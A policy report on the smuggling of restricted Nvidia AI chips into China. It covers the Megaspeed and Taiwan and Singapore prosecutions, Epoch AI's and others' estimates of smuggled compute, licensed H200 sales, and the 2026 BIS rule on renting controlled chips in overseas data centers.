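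BIS has required a license for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries since 2023, so the legality of these purchases depends partly on who owns Megaspeed. C4ADS examined corporate records and found a network of beneficial owners (the people and companies that ultimately own or control a business) who "may have ties" to China. This finding is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish that Megaspeed has a Chinese parent company.

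Investigators also have to establish where the chips went. Megaspeed rented much of its hardware to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed* (2026). Such rental was mostly lawful at the time, so a large volume of imports could reflect a real rental business, smuggling, or both.

The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) goes through a timeline of the case that the Commerce and Justice departments published in November 2026. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Commerce agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

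BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until November 23, 2026, 17 months after the visit. A listed company needs a license for US goods and technology, which BIS normally refuses. The notice also covered six other companies, including Speedmatrix (a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed) and a Singapore unit of Alibaba. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). It can list a company on that basis without proving that any chips were diverted. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. Alibaba calls the listing of its unit erroneous and denies diverting chips.

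The practical effect of the listing is in dispute. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that BIS had omitted the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to foreign-made goods that contain US technology or are made with it. The designation is relevant because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* responds that another rule already gives the United States jurisdiction over advanced AI chips wherever they are made. If this is right, the omission matters mainly for slower chips. In any case, Megaspeed had lost Nvidia as a supplier more than a year before the listing.

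### Prosecutions in Taiwan and Singapore

Transit countries have started to bring their own cases. Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in Taiwan, indicted nine people over the export of servers with Nvidia's B300, a newer and much faster chip than the H100. The case involves 130 servers, 74 of which allegedly entered China. EconoTimes dates the indictment to August 24, 2026, but other reports place it in September.

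In Singapore, prosecutors accuse Alan Wei Zhaolun, an executive at the Aperia Group, and three others of misrepresenting themselves to obtain Nvidia servers that then went to China. Wei pleaded not guilty (Hess, 2026, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*). This is a fraud case, and a country that does not enforce US export controls as such can still prosecute someone for lying to a supplier.

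### Why resale inside China is open

Secrecy matters much less once the chips reach China. US rules still legally apply to them, but US agents cannot search a warehouse in Shenzhen or arrest its owner, and Chinese authorities have no duty to enforce American export law. The Chinese government objects to the controls, and a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington told Gerut that they violate the principles of a market economy. A reseller in China therefore has little to fear from naming the chips it sells, and a university that wants a particular chip has good reason to name it in a contract.

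C4ADS used this openness to find buyers by searching Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 for restricted Nvidia chips. It found that universities and research institutions had acquired at least 56, worth $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defense industry. Companies without credentials supplied the chips, usually as one item in a contract worth millions of dollars. The chips cost about $30,000 each on average, whereas Hsu paid Lenovo about $22,500 per H100. The models may differ, so the price gap is only weak evidence of the resellers' margin.

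Fifty-six chips would fill seven ordinary servers, far too few to train a large model, but they are evidence that public institutions can buy restricted hardware through published contracts. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, over about six months, and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Private companies do not have to publish such contracts.

C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Their average value, $268,000, is close to the price of a single server in the Lui case. Their total value is less than 3 percent of what Super Micro's customer allegedly diverted in a few weeks. Researchers can identify a shipment from trade data only if someone declared its contents accurately enough, so this method probably finds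 careless or confident sellers more easily than large organized schemes.

Lawful imports now make it harder to identify smuggled chips in China. Since BIS began reviewing H200 sales to China case by case in January 2026, an H200 there may have arrived under a license. Advertisements and university contracts don't usually show whether a chip was licensed or smuggled, so an investigator would need the chip's serial number and sales history. Legal supply may also reduce demand for smuggled H200s, as The Wire China notes, but it doesn't help buyers who want faster chips that remain under tighter controls.

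### Nvidia's position

Prosecutors have not charged Nvidia in any of these cases. The company says it follows the law and helps to catch smugglers. After Lui's arrest, it called smuggling "a losing proposition — legally, economically and technically", according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. It refuses to repair or support restricted products in China, and told The Wire China that building data centers from smuggled parts was a nonstarter. It also argues that the Chinese military has plenty of domestic chips and doesn't need American ones.

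The technical argument is somewhat persuasive for the very largest clusters. Lennart Heim, an independent policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like Hao Global's were unlikely to supply clusters of a hundred thousand chips or more, but that smaller quantities could still go to research institutions or military users. Such quantities could also be useful to a developer well below the frontier. The Super Micro indictment concerns finished servers, so a buyer would avoid much of the difficulty of assembling parts.

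Critics mostly object that Nvidia didn't ask enough questions. Daniel Remler, a former head of AI policy at the State Department, told Bloomberg that he had never received a clear answer about how Southeast Asia could absorb so many chips without serving customers in China. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client in the Megaspeed case. Nvidia rejects the idea that it should have been suspicious of a buyer with more servers than data center space. It told Bloomberg that a start-up's plan to grow in a friendly country is an opportunity for the United States, and that the servers can help a young company borrow money for a building.

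That is a reasonable account of how some data centers get started, but a front company would say the same thing. A supplier could ask for a lease and a power contract, and some months later for proof that the servers were running, without turning real start-ups away. It is less clear how much of this checking is Nvidia's job, because server makers such as Lenovo and Super Micro often make the final sale. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that Nvidia's checks could be perfect and still fail if the server maker's were poor.

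Nvidia recently formed a committee to oversee export compliance, and on November 30, 2026 it announced a new compliance officer who would report to the chief executive and the board. It still opposes a bill that would require makers of advanced chips to verify the chips' location and report diversion, according to *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics.

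### The agency that polices the trade

Gerut reports that the Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions for BIS for fiscal year 2027. This would double the export control workforce. Congress had already approved an extra $44 million and posts for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. Even the requested annual budget would be less than the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went from one Thai buyer to China in a few weeks. Megaspeed's reported imports were worth about ten times as much.

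The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processes licenses and enforces controls on many products besides AI servers, including the ordinary chips that end up in Russian missiles. Only some of its staff can work on AI servers, and some of those who did have left. The Wire China reports that staff have left BIS steadily since the start of 2025, including two officials who worked on China's access to technology and whom the administration reportedly forced out. Before it listed Megaspeed, BIS had not added a company to the Entity List since October 2025.

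An increase in prosecutions could mean better enforcement, more smuggling, or both. The Commerce and Justice departments count 17 defendants in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling, involving billions of dollars' worth of goods. BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures in the 12 months to May 2026, but $252 million came from Applied Materials, which had illegally shipped chipmaking equipment to China. Such totals are therefore a poor measure of how many smuggled AI chips the agency catches.

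Grunewald thinks the people who handle the goods could be a cheaper source of leads. A warehouse worker or sales assistant may know that a server's paperwork is false long before federal officials have a reason to check it. BIS found Hao Global's relabeled chips after someone told agents about a warehouse in New Jersey. A bipartisan bill in Congress would strengthen the incentives to report export violations, and Grunewald suggests that informants could receive a share of the resulting penalty.

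## Estimates of how much compute has been smuggled

Prosecutors can charge only the schemes they discover, so an estimate of the whole trade has to include a guess about the rest. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed attempt, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of the AI compute in China and 3 percent of the world's, about as much as xAI had at the time. Their share of China's compute would be about a fifth at the low end of the interval and more than half at the high end. These totals exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

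The interval comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a range the researchers find plausible, calculates a total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle total, and 90 percent of the totals fall inside the interval. If the researchers chose a poor range for an important input, the interval will be wrong too.

Epoch AI estimates the amount of smuggled compute in two ways. One starts from alleged smuggling cases, and the other starts from the number of vendors selling smuggled chips in China. In principle both should give the same total, because a smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and reach a buyer in China.

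### From alleged cases to a total

The diversion estimate starts from 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Super Micro's Thai customer (about 141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (about 111,000) account for 89 percent of that compute. The smallest case involves a student with six A100s.

Epoch AI then makes two adjustments. Some allegations are false or exaggerated, so it multiplies the total by an accuracy rate, with a median of 80 percent. Other smuggling has never come to light, so it divides by a detection rate, the share of all smuggled compute that appears in known cases:

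smuggled compute = alleged compute × accuracy ÷ detection rate

The result depends most on the detection rate, which has a median of about 25 percent. Epoch AI gives the 90 percent range for this rate as 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note. The table below applies the formula using each of these rates, first to the full 282,000 H100e and then with the two largest cases discounted.

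| Detection rate | All cases at full size | Two largest cases discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million H100e | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 |
| 60% | 380,000 | 260,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 | 190,000 |

The second column of results helps explain why the diversion side has a median of only about 530,000 H100e, well below the simple formula's 900,000. Epoch AI discounts individual cases before it applies the general accuracy rate. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro's servers went to China, because the indictment alleges that most of them did but gives no total. For Megaspeed, it assumes between zero and 50,000 chips. Using the midpoints of both ranges reduces the starting total from 282,000 to about 191,000 H100e, and the result at 25 percent detection to about 610,000. Discounts on smaller cases and the shapes of the probability distributions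 probably account for the remaining difference.

### Counting sellers inside China

Journalists have found far more sellers in China than prosecutors have charged elsewhere. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock restricted chips. Many sellers handled a few dozen chips a month, but one told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

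To turn such reports into a total, Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the chips each one sells in a year. It takes this method and most of the numbers from an earlier model in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The paper estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Following the paper, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors for that year, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips.

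The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor, which multiply to 118,000 chips a year. Epoch AI also assumes that 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through vendors a reporter could find, and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. Dividing by 0.82 to include the rest gives about 144,000. The low ends of the ranges (38 vendors selling 204 chips each) give vendor sales of fewer than 8,000 chips a year, and the high ends (150 vendors selling 12,000 each) give 1.8 million.

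The width of the final range also depends on whether the vendors' sales rise and fall together. Epoch AI's simulation gives all vendors a shared market-wide change and then varies each one individually. Drawing every vendor's sales separately would make the total look far too certain, because good and bad years would largely cancel out, while drawing one average for all of them would make the total vary too much.

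Fewer reports counted vendors in 2025, so Epoch AI widens its range for that year to 20 to 200 vendors. It also allows for much larger sellers from April to July, when the United States was blocking sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier rules. The Financial Times reported that one company, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips in those months. The resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e and a 90 percent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million, compared with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million for the diversion estimate.

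### How the two sides become one figure

Epoch AI pairs random draws from the two sides and takes a weighted average of each pair, giving the diversion side more weight because indictments give specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, which is closer to the other side's median of 700,000 than to the diversion side's 530,000, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values. At equal weights, for example, draws of 400,000 and 2 million average 1.2 million, far above either median. Low draws can't pull the average down as much, since neither side can go below zero.

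Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval, because a very high draw from one is usually paired with a more ordinary draw from the other. The narrower interval is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent. If journalists and prosecutors have both missed the same kind of scheme, such as a large Chinese company running its own front companies, both estimates will be too low and averaging won't correct them. The true uncertainty may therefore be wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

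### Three estimates with shared inputs

A third estimate comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter, put the smuggled total at 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI dates the article to April 2025, but this must be a mistake, because Zakaria's calculation includes the Super Micro charges of March 2026. The article appeared between those charges and Epoch AI's report of April 29, 2026.

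The table gives medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. Epoch AI converted the Grunewald and Fist figures to H100e and calculated the two-year chip count for ChinaTalk by combining the two earlier models.

| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | No separate estimate | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
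| Chips, both years | – | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | No separate estimate | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| H100e, both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The estimates differ less in the number of chips than in their computing capacity, and much of the difference in capacity comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 83 percent were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67 percent in Grunewald and Fist's model, which includes a larger share of older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were B200s or B300s, and it counts one B200 as roughly 2.5 H100s. ChinaTalk assumes fewer of these newer chips in 2025, but it counts each of Grunewald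 and Fist's 140,000 chips as a full H100e and adds 312,000 to reach its total of 452,000. Using Epoch AI's conversion for 2024 would lower that total to about 415,000.

The three estimates are similar mostly because they apply similar assumptions to similar reports, so their agreement offers little reassurance. ChinaTalk takes its entire 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist and uses a similar simulation for 2025, while the resale side of Epoch AI's estimate relies on Grunewald and Fist's vendor counts and sales volumes. Both later estimates also draw on the Super Micro indictment and the same Financial Times investigation, and Epoch AI thanks Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria for their feedback.

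Grunewald and Fist's earlier forecast shows how uncertain these estimates are. In October 2023, they estimated a 50 percent chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Less than two years later, their median estimate for 2024 was 11 times as high, because journalists had since reported on a much larger trade.

### Weak points in the evidence

Most of the alleged compute comes from cases that no court has decided. Sun's guilty plea, months after Epoch AI published its model, strengthened the Super Micro case but didn't establish how many servers reached China. The evidence on Megaspeed is thinner. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and that Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI's list includes the difference of 50,000. Some of those chips could have been in storage or at a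 site that Nvidia hadn't counted.

With 80 percent accuracy and 25 percent detection, each H100e on the list adds 3.2 H100e to the estimated total. Megaspeed's missing chips would add about 355,000 H100e if they all went to China, and nothing if they were found in a Malaysian warehouse. This one company, which prosecutors have not charged, can therefore change the estimate by more than half of its 660,000 median.

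Scaling up from known cases also means that a newly discovered case can raise the estimate even though the number of chips smuggled hasn't changed. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when Zakaria added the Super Micro case, in which prosecutors unsealed an indictment in 2026. A new case increases the known total, but it also means that investigators have detected a larger share of the trade. A model that keeps the detection rate fixed counts only the first effect. The charges against Greg Lui, which came after all three estimates, would add about 3 percent to Epoch AI's list if his servers held 8,500 H100s, but it isn't clear that they should raise the estimate.

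Epoch AI bases its detection rate partly on figures it cites for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). These are better analogies than drug smuggling, because chip smugglers leave invoices and bank transfers, and one arrest can expose years of earlier sales. But tax authorities can estimate how much evasion they usually miss by auditing a random sample of returns, and nobody has published a comparable inspection of exported AI chips.

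Grunewald and Fist give reasons to suspect that the detection rate for smuggled chips is low. In mid-2025, BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Researchers traced many Western chips in Russian weapons because Ukrainian soldiers collected the wreckage, but no one is collecting servers from Chinese data centers for researchers to examine.

The same chips may also appear in the evidence more than once. The Financial Times found that Chinese companies had obtained more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips between April and July 2025, and often mentioned Super Micro servers. The $510 million worth of servers in the Super Micro indictment allegedly reached China during part of that period. Nobody outside the investigation can say how many machines are included in both figures. Epoch AI averages its two sides rather than adding them, so an overlap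 between them wouldn't inflate the total. It would make them less independent, though, which would weaken the case for a narrower interval. An overlap within the list of diversion cases would be more serious, because Epoch AI adds those cases together before scaling them up.

Online advertisements are even weaker evidence. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites in late 2024 and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Among listings that stated the seller's stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applying these averages to every listing gives nearly 100,000 chips. But some of the advertisements were probably fake, and several sellers could have been offering the same stock. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as proof that a market exists.

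In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records, a method that needs neither a vendor count nor a detection rate. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of matching exports. Smugglers have to deceive officials in Malaysia but have less reason to lie to Chinese customs, so large-scale smuggling would produce a gap like this. At about $17,700 per H100e, the price in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy around 180,000 H100e.

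Such gaps can have innocent causes. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore may count as Malaysian in Chinese records and as an export to Singapore in Malaysian ones. Some of the servers may also have had no restricted chips. Epoch AI says only that the data are consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. Still, because this evidence comes from a different source and covers just one transit country, it makes a total in the low hundreds of thousands of H100e more plausible, though it can't confirm 660,000.

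### Prices on the black market

Buyers in China have paid surprisingly little extra for smuggled chips. The median price in the reports that Grunewald and Fist collected was 1.3 times the manufacturer's list price, and delivery in 2024 took weeks rather than months. Some markups have been larger. Epoch AI estimates that one broker charged $103 million for an order that had cost about $50 million from the manufacturer, while another sold $180 million worth of hardware for $230 million. A third arranged a $120 million order of servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip.

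The markup has to cover front companies, extra shipping and the risk of losing the goods. If smuggling had been difficult or dangerous in 2024, buyers would probably have paid a markup of more than 30 percent. A small markup therefore suggests that enforcement was not restricting supply very much. It is little help in estimating volume, because a handful of sellers with few customers might charge the same. The sample is also small and includes prices that sellers quoted to journalists.

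Even this markup makes smuggling profitable. Grunewald and Fist calculate a gross profit of $9,000 per chip, or $900 million a year on 100,000 chips. By comparison, BIS spent $55 million on all its export enforcement in 2024.

The Financial Times's $1 billion finding is a useful check on the larger totals. Epoch AI converts it to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, by assuming that 55 percent were B200s. At that pace, smugglers would have moved about 176,000 H100e over the full year, little more than a third of Epoch AI's median for 2025. The newspaper can't have found every sale, but the H20 restrictions also gave buyers an unusually strong reason to look for smuggled chips in those months. Epoch AI's median can be right only if there was a great deal of trade that the reporters did not see.

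### What licensed sales do to smuggling

A company that can lawfully buy an H200 from Nvidia gets a warranty and avoids the smuggler's markup. Forkast, a technology news site, puts the price of the H200s that Chinese companies ordered after the January 2026 rule change at roughly $27,000 each. That is much less than the $50,000 per chip in the 2024 server order, although the 2024 figure also covers the other expensive parts of a server.

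The US Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to licensing data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on November 19, 2026. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that the approved chips included Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. Tencent received approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military.

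An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so 879,000 of them would supply about 879,000 H100e, a third more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled through 2025. But approval only permits shipment, and none of the H200s had arrived by May, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official who heads BIS, told the committee that there had been "minimal exports" so far, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Nvidia said in November that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China.

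The Chinese government caused some of the delay. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for these orders by early March 2026, then halted production while it waited for Chinese import approvals. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said later that month that the approvals had come and production would restart. Even when Washington licenses a sale, therefore, the Chinese government may still block it.

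So few licensed H200s have been delivered that they can't yet have done much to reduce smuggling. The H20 offers slightly better evidence of how legal sales affect smuggling. When the United States lifted its restrictions on that chip in July 2025, demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall, according to Epoch AI. China then restricted H20 imports, and it is unclear whether demand for smuggled chips rose again. Licensed sales also don't cover the B200, which the Financial Times described as the most sought-after smuggled chip in 2025.

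China could end up with more computing power even if licensed sales put smugglers out of business. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 is 480,000 H100e, and six months of sales approvals cover nearly twice that. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, objects to the sales partly for this reason. He argues that the controls have worked by driving China into "increasingly desperate illicit procurement", and that selling it advanced chips would give up the advantage.

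Moolenaar's objection is about the total amount of compute, but an official who wants to know who is using the chips might prefer licensed ones, because each shipment has a named buyer and an approved quantity.

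## Renting controlled chips in overseas data centers

When the US government licenses a chip sale to a Chinese company, it learns the buyer's name. If the same company rents chips in Malaysia, the export papers accurately list the Malaysian data center as the buyer, but not the Chinese company. Until November 2026, US export controls appeared to allow such rentals. BIS then issued the remote access rule, which extends its license requirement to chips in foreign data centers that provide large amounts of computing capacity to companies from China and other restricted countries.

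### How a rental works

A data center operator in Malaysia buys Nvidia servers in its own name. Before November 2026, a Malaysian-owned company normally needed no US license to do this. A developer in Shenzhen signs a contract for a block of the servers, directly or through a foreign subsidiary, and receives a login. Its engineers upload code and training data, start the training run and monitor it from China. When the run finishes, they download the model's parameters, which gives the developer the same model it would have had if it had imported the servers. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the download takes less than two hours at one gigabit a second.

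The US government has more influence over rented chips than over smuggled ones. A data center operator can disconnect a tenant at any time, and it has a reason to cooperate with US officials because it will want to buy newer chips in a few years. US officials have no similar leverage over a reseller in Shenzhen. However, a disconnected tenant keeps any models it has already downloaded.

### Why the rules seemed to allow it

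US export controls cover commodities, software and technology. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that these controls don't apply to providing computing capacity through a cloud or a grid (a network of shared computers), because the provider sends the user none of the three. BIS reaffirmed the position in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that data centers could therefore serve customers in places where the hardware itself would have needed a license. BIS had similarly taken the view that foreigners could remotely use software on US servers without an export taking place, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

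The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted this position long before it controlled AI chips. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) began to require a license for advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever that entity operated. But a commentary in the National Law Review (2026) points out that the rule did not expressly mention renting. The AI diffusion framework of January 2025 would have limited rentals through its restrictions on AI models, but BIS never enforced it.

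On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the 2023 license requirement still applied to Chinese companies' sites outside China. It added that, "until further notice", genuine data center operators who otherwise complied with the regulations did not have to stop using their chips. An operator with Chinese tenants could easily have taken this as permission to continue, although BIS did not mention remote customers.

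### Known cases and scale

Import figures give some evidence of how large the rental business became. According to the National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced US AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. It attributes this to data centers that opened in Southeast Asia to serve customers in China, though it says smugglers probably took some of the chips. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), another law firm's summary, also describes restricted companies renting capacity in the region. Customs records don't show who uses a server after it arrives, so imports give only an upper limit on rentals.

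The clearest named example is Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that reportedly rented much of its hardware to Alibaba. Nvidia counted roughly 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. If half of them were as fast as H100s and formed a single cluster, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. It is unclear how many of the chips Alibaba used, or whether it used them for training.

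One company's inventory isn't enough to estimate the size of the whole trade. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled compute excludes rentals, so Chinese developers have had access to more computing power than smuggled and lawfully imported chips provide. Officials would need the operators' customer records to find out how much more. They may get some of these records under the new rule, which requires operators with large Chinese tenants to apply for licenses.

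### What the remote access rule requires

BIS released the rule on November 15, 2026, and it took effect four days later. It is an interim final rule, which means BIS enforces it while collecting public comments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the comment period runs until January 19, 2027, so BIS will probably not make major changes before then.

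In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the main license requirement applies to anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, or servers containing them, if all of the following are true:

- The hardware is going to a data center outside the United States.
- The data center provides, or will provide, access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. This is the sum of the total processing performance of the chips involved.
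- That capacity is for companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
- The exporter has "knowledge" of this, which under US export law includes being aware of a high probability.

Under the rule, BIS reviews applications case by case, so operators can still make large rentals to Chinese companies if BIS approves. Even a rejected application would give officials information they have mostly lacked, since the applicant has to explain who wants the chips.

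An operator can also need a license long after the chips arrive. Suppose a Malaysian data center buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a company in Beijing. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer within Malaysia, even though nobody moves the hardware. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the license requirement applies to whoever possesses the chips or is responsible for them, including an operator that had no part in importing them. American companies that run data centers abroad are not exempt.

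Even when a sale needs no license, the exporter must tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use would need one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A foreign company can't avoid the rule by building US chips into its own product, because BIS applies the rule however small the chips' share of the product's value. Many other export controls exempt foreign products when American parts make up only a small share of their value.

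Commercial recommender systems are exempt. These are tools, such as the software that orders a social media feed, that companies design and use exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate new content. BIS considers recommender systems less of a security threat, but the exporter must still report the arrangement. An operator can't easily verify that a tenant with a few thousand chips uses them only for recommendations.

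### The 12,000,000 TPP threshold

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 (989.5 trillion operations a second times 16 bits), so it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold of 12,000,000. The National Law Review made the same calculation for several chips, using approximate TPP figures.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Smallest number above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
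| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

At 40 percent of their peak speed, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 FLOP a second and would take nearly 13 months to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. The same run would take about 10 months at 50 percent and about 17 at 30 percent. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years at 40 percent. A developer that rents just below the threshold from one data center therefore can't train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but it can train useful smaller ones. In 90 days it could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

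The cost would not prevent such a training run. Renting 758 H100s for thirteen months amounts to about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $21 million at the late November price of $2.95 an hour.

The threshold is low compared with earlier US policy. The diffusion framework would have let a customer buy up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, more than twice the threshold. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centers of more than 10 megawatts. At the power demand Sastry and colleagues give for large H100 clusters, 758 chips draw about one megawatt before cooling.

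Capacity is also an imperfect proxy for training compute. If a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s for two days, the data center exceeds the threshold, although the company could perform fewer than 10^23 FLOP in that time. A company that rents 700 for 14 months stays below the threshold and could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. BIS presumably chose capacity because a supplier can count chips before a sale, but nobody can know in advance how long or how efficiently a tenant will train.

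According to WilmerHale, BIS adds up the access that all restricted companies receive at one data center or across "linked data centers", rather than counting each tenant separately. Twenty small Chinese customers with 40 H100s each would together exceed the threshold, even if none of them trained a large model. But one developer could rent 700 chips from each of three unconnected operators without any of the three exceeding it.

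The provision on linked data centers is meant to prevent operators from splitting their capacity between sites. It covers facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, whether they are linked by a physical cable or a digital connection. Two halls in Johor that an operator runs as one pool would clearly count together. It is less clear whether two unrelated data centers would count together if a tenant connected servers at both, and the operators might not know about the connection. The provision also does not clearly cover a developer that moves a partly trained model from one site to another.

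### Checks on customers and their customers

BIS classifies a tenant by the headquarters of its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company therefore counts as Chinese, even if it employs only Singaporeans and pays from a local bank account.

Suppliers must also obtain information about the data center's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the rule by moving their headquarters or spinning off a subsidiary. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) suggests that BIS may be stretching the meaning of "ultimate parent" to cover control as well as ownership. A cautious supplier might therefore treat a start-up that moved from Beijing to Singapore as restricted if it still has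 Chinese founders and investors, even though it has no Chinese parent company.

The duty extends to the tenant's own customers. If a Singaporean company without Chinese owners rents 1,000 H100s and trains a model for a company in Beijing, BIS considers the data center to be providing that capacity "for" the Beijing company. The Holland & Knight summary quotes a passage from the rule's preamble that also includes tenants who provide AI models to restricted companies. Read literally, this passage could cover a European developer that rents chips in Malaysia and sells its finished model to a Chinese manufacturer. BIS probably doesn't want a license application for every such sale, and companies have good reason to ask for a clearer limit during the comment period.

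If a data center refuses to answer the supplier's questions or does not know the answers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. The National Law Review describes this as due diligence two layers deep, because a server maker must now know its customer's customers.

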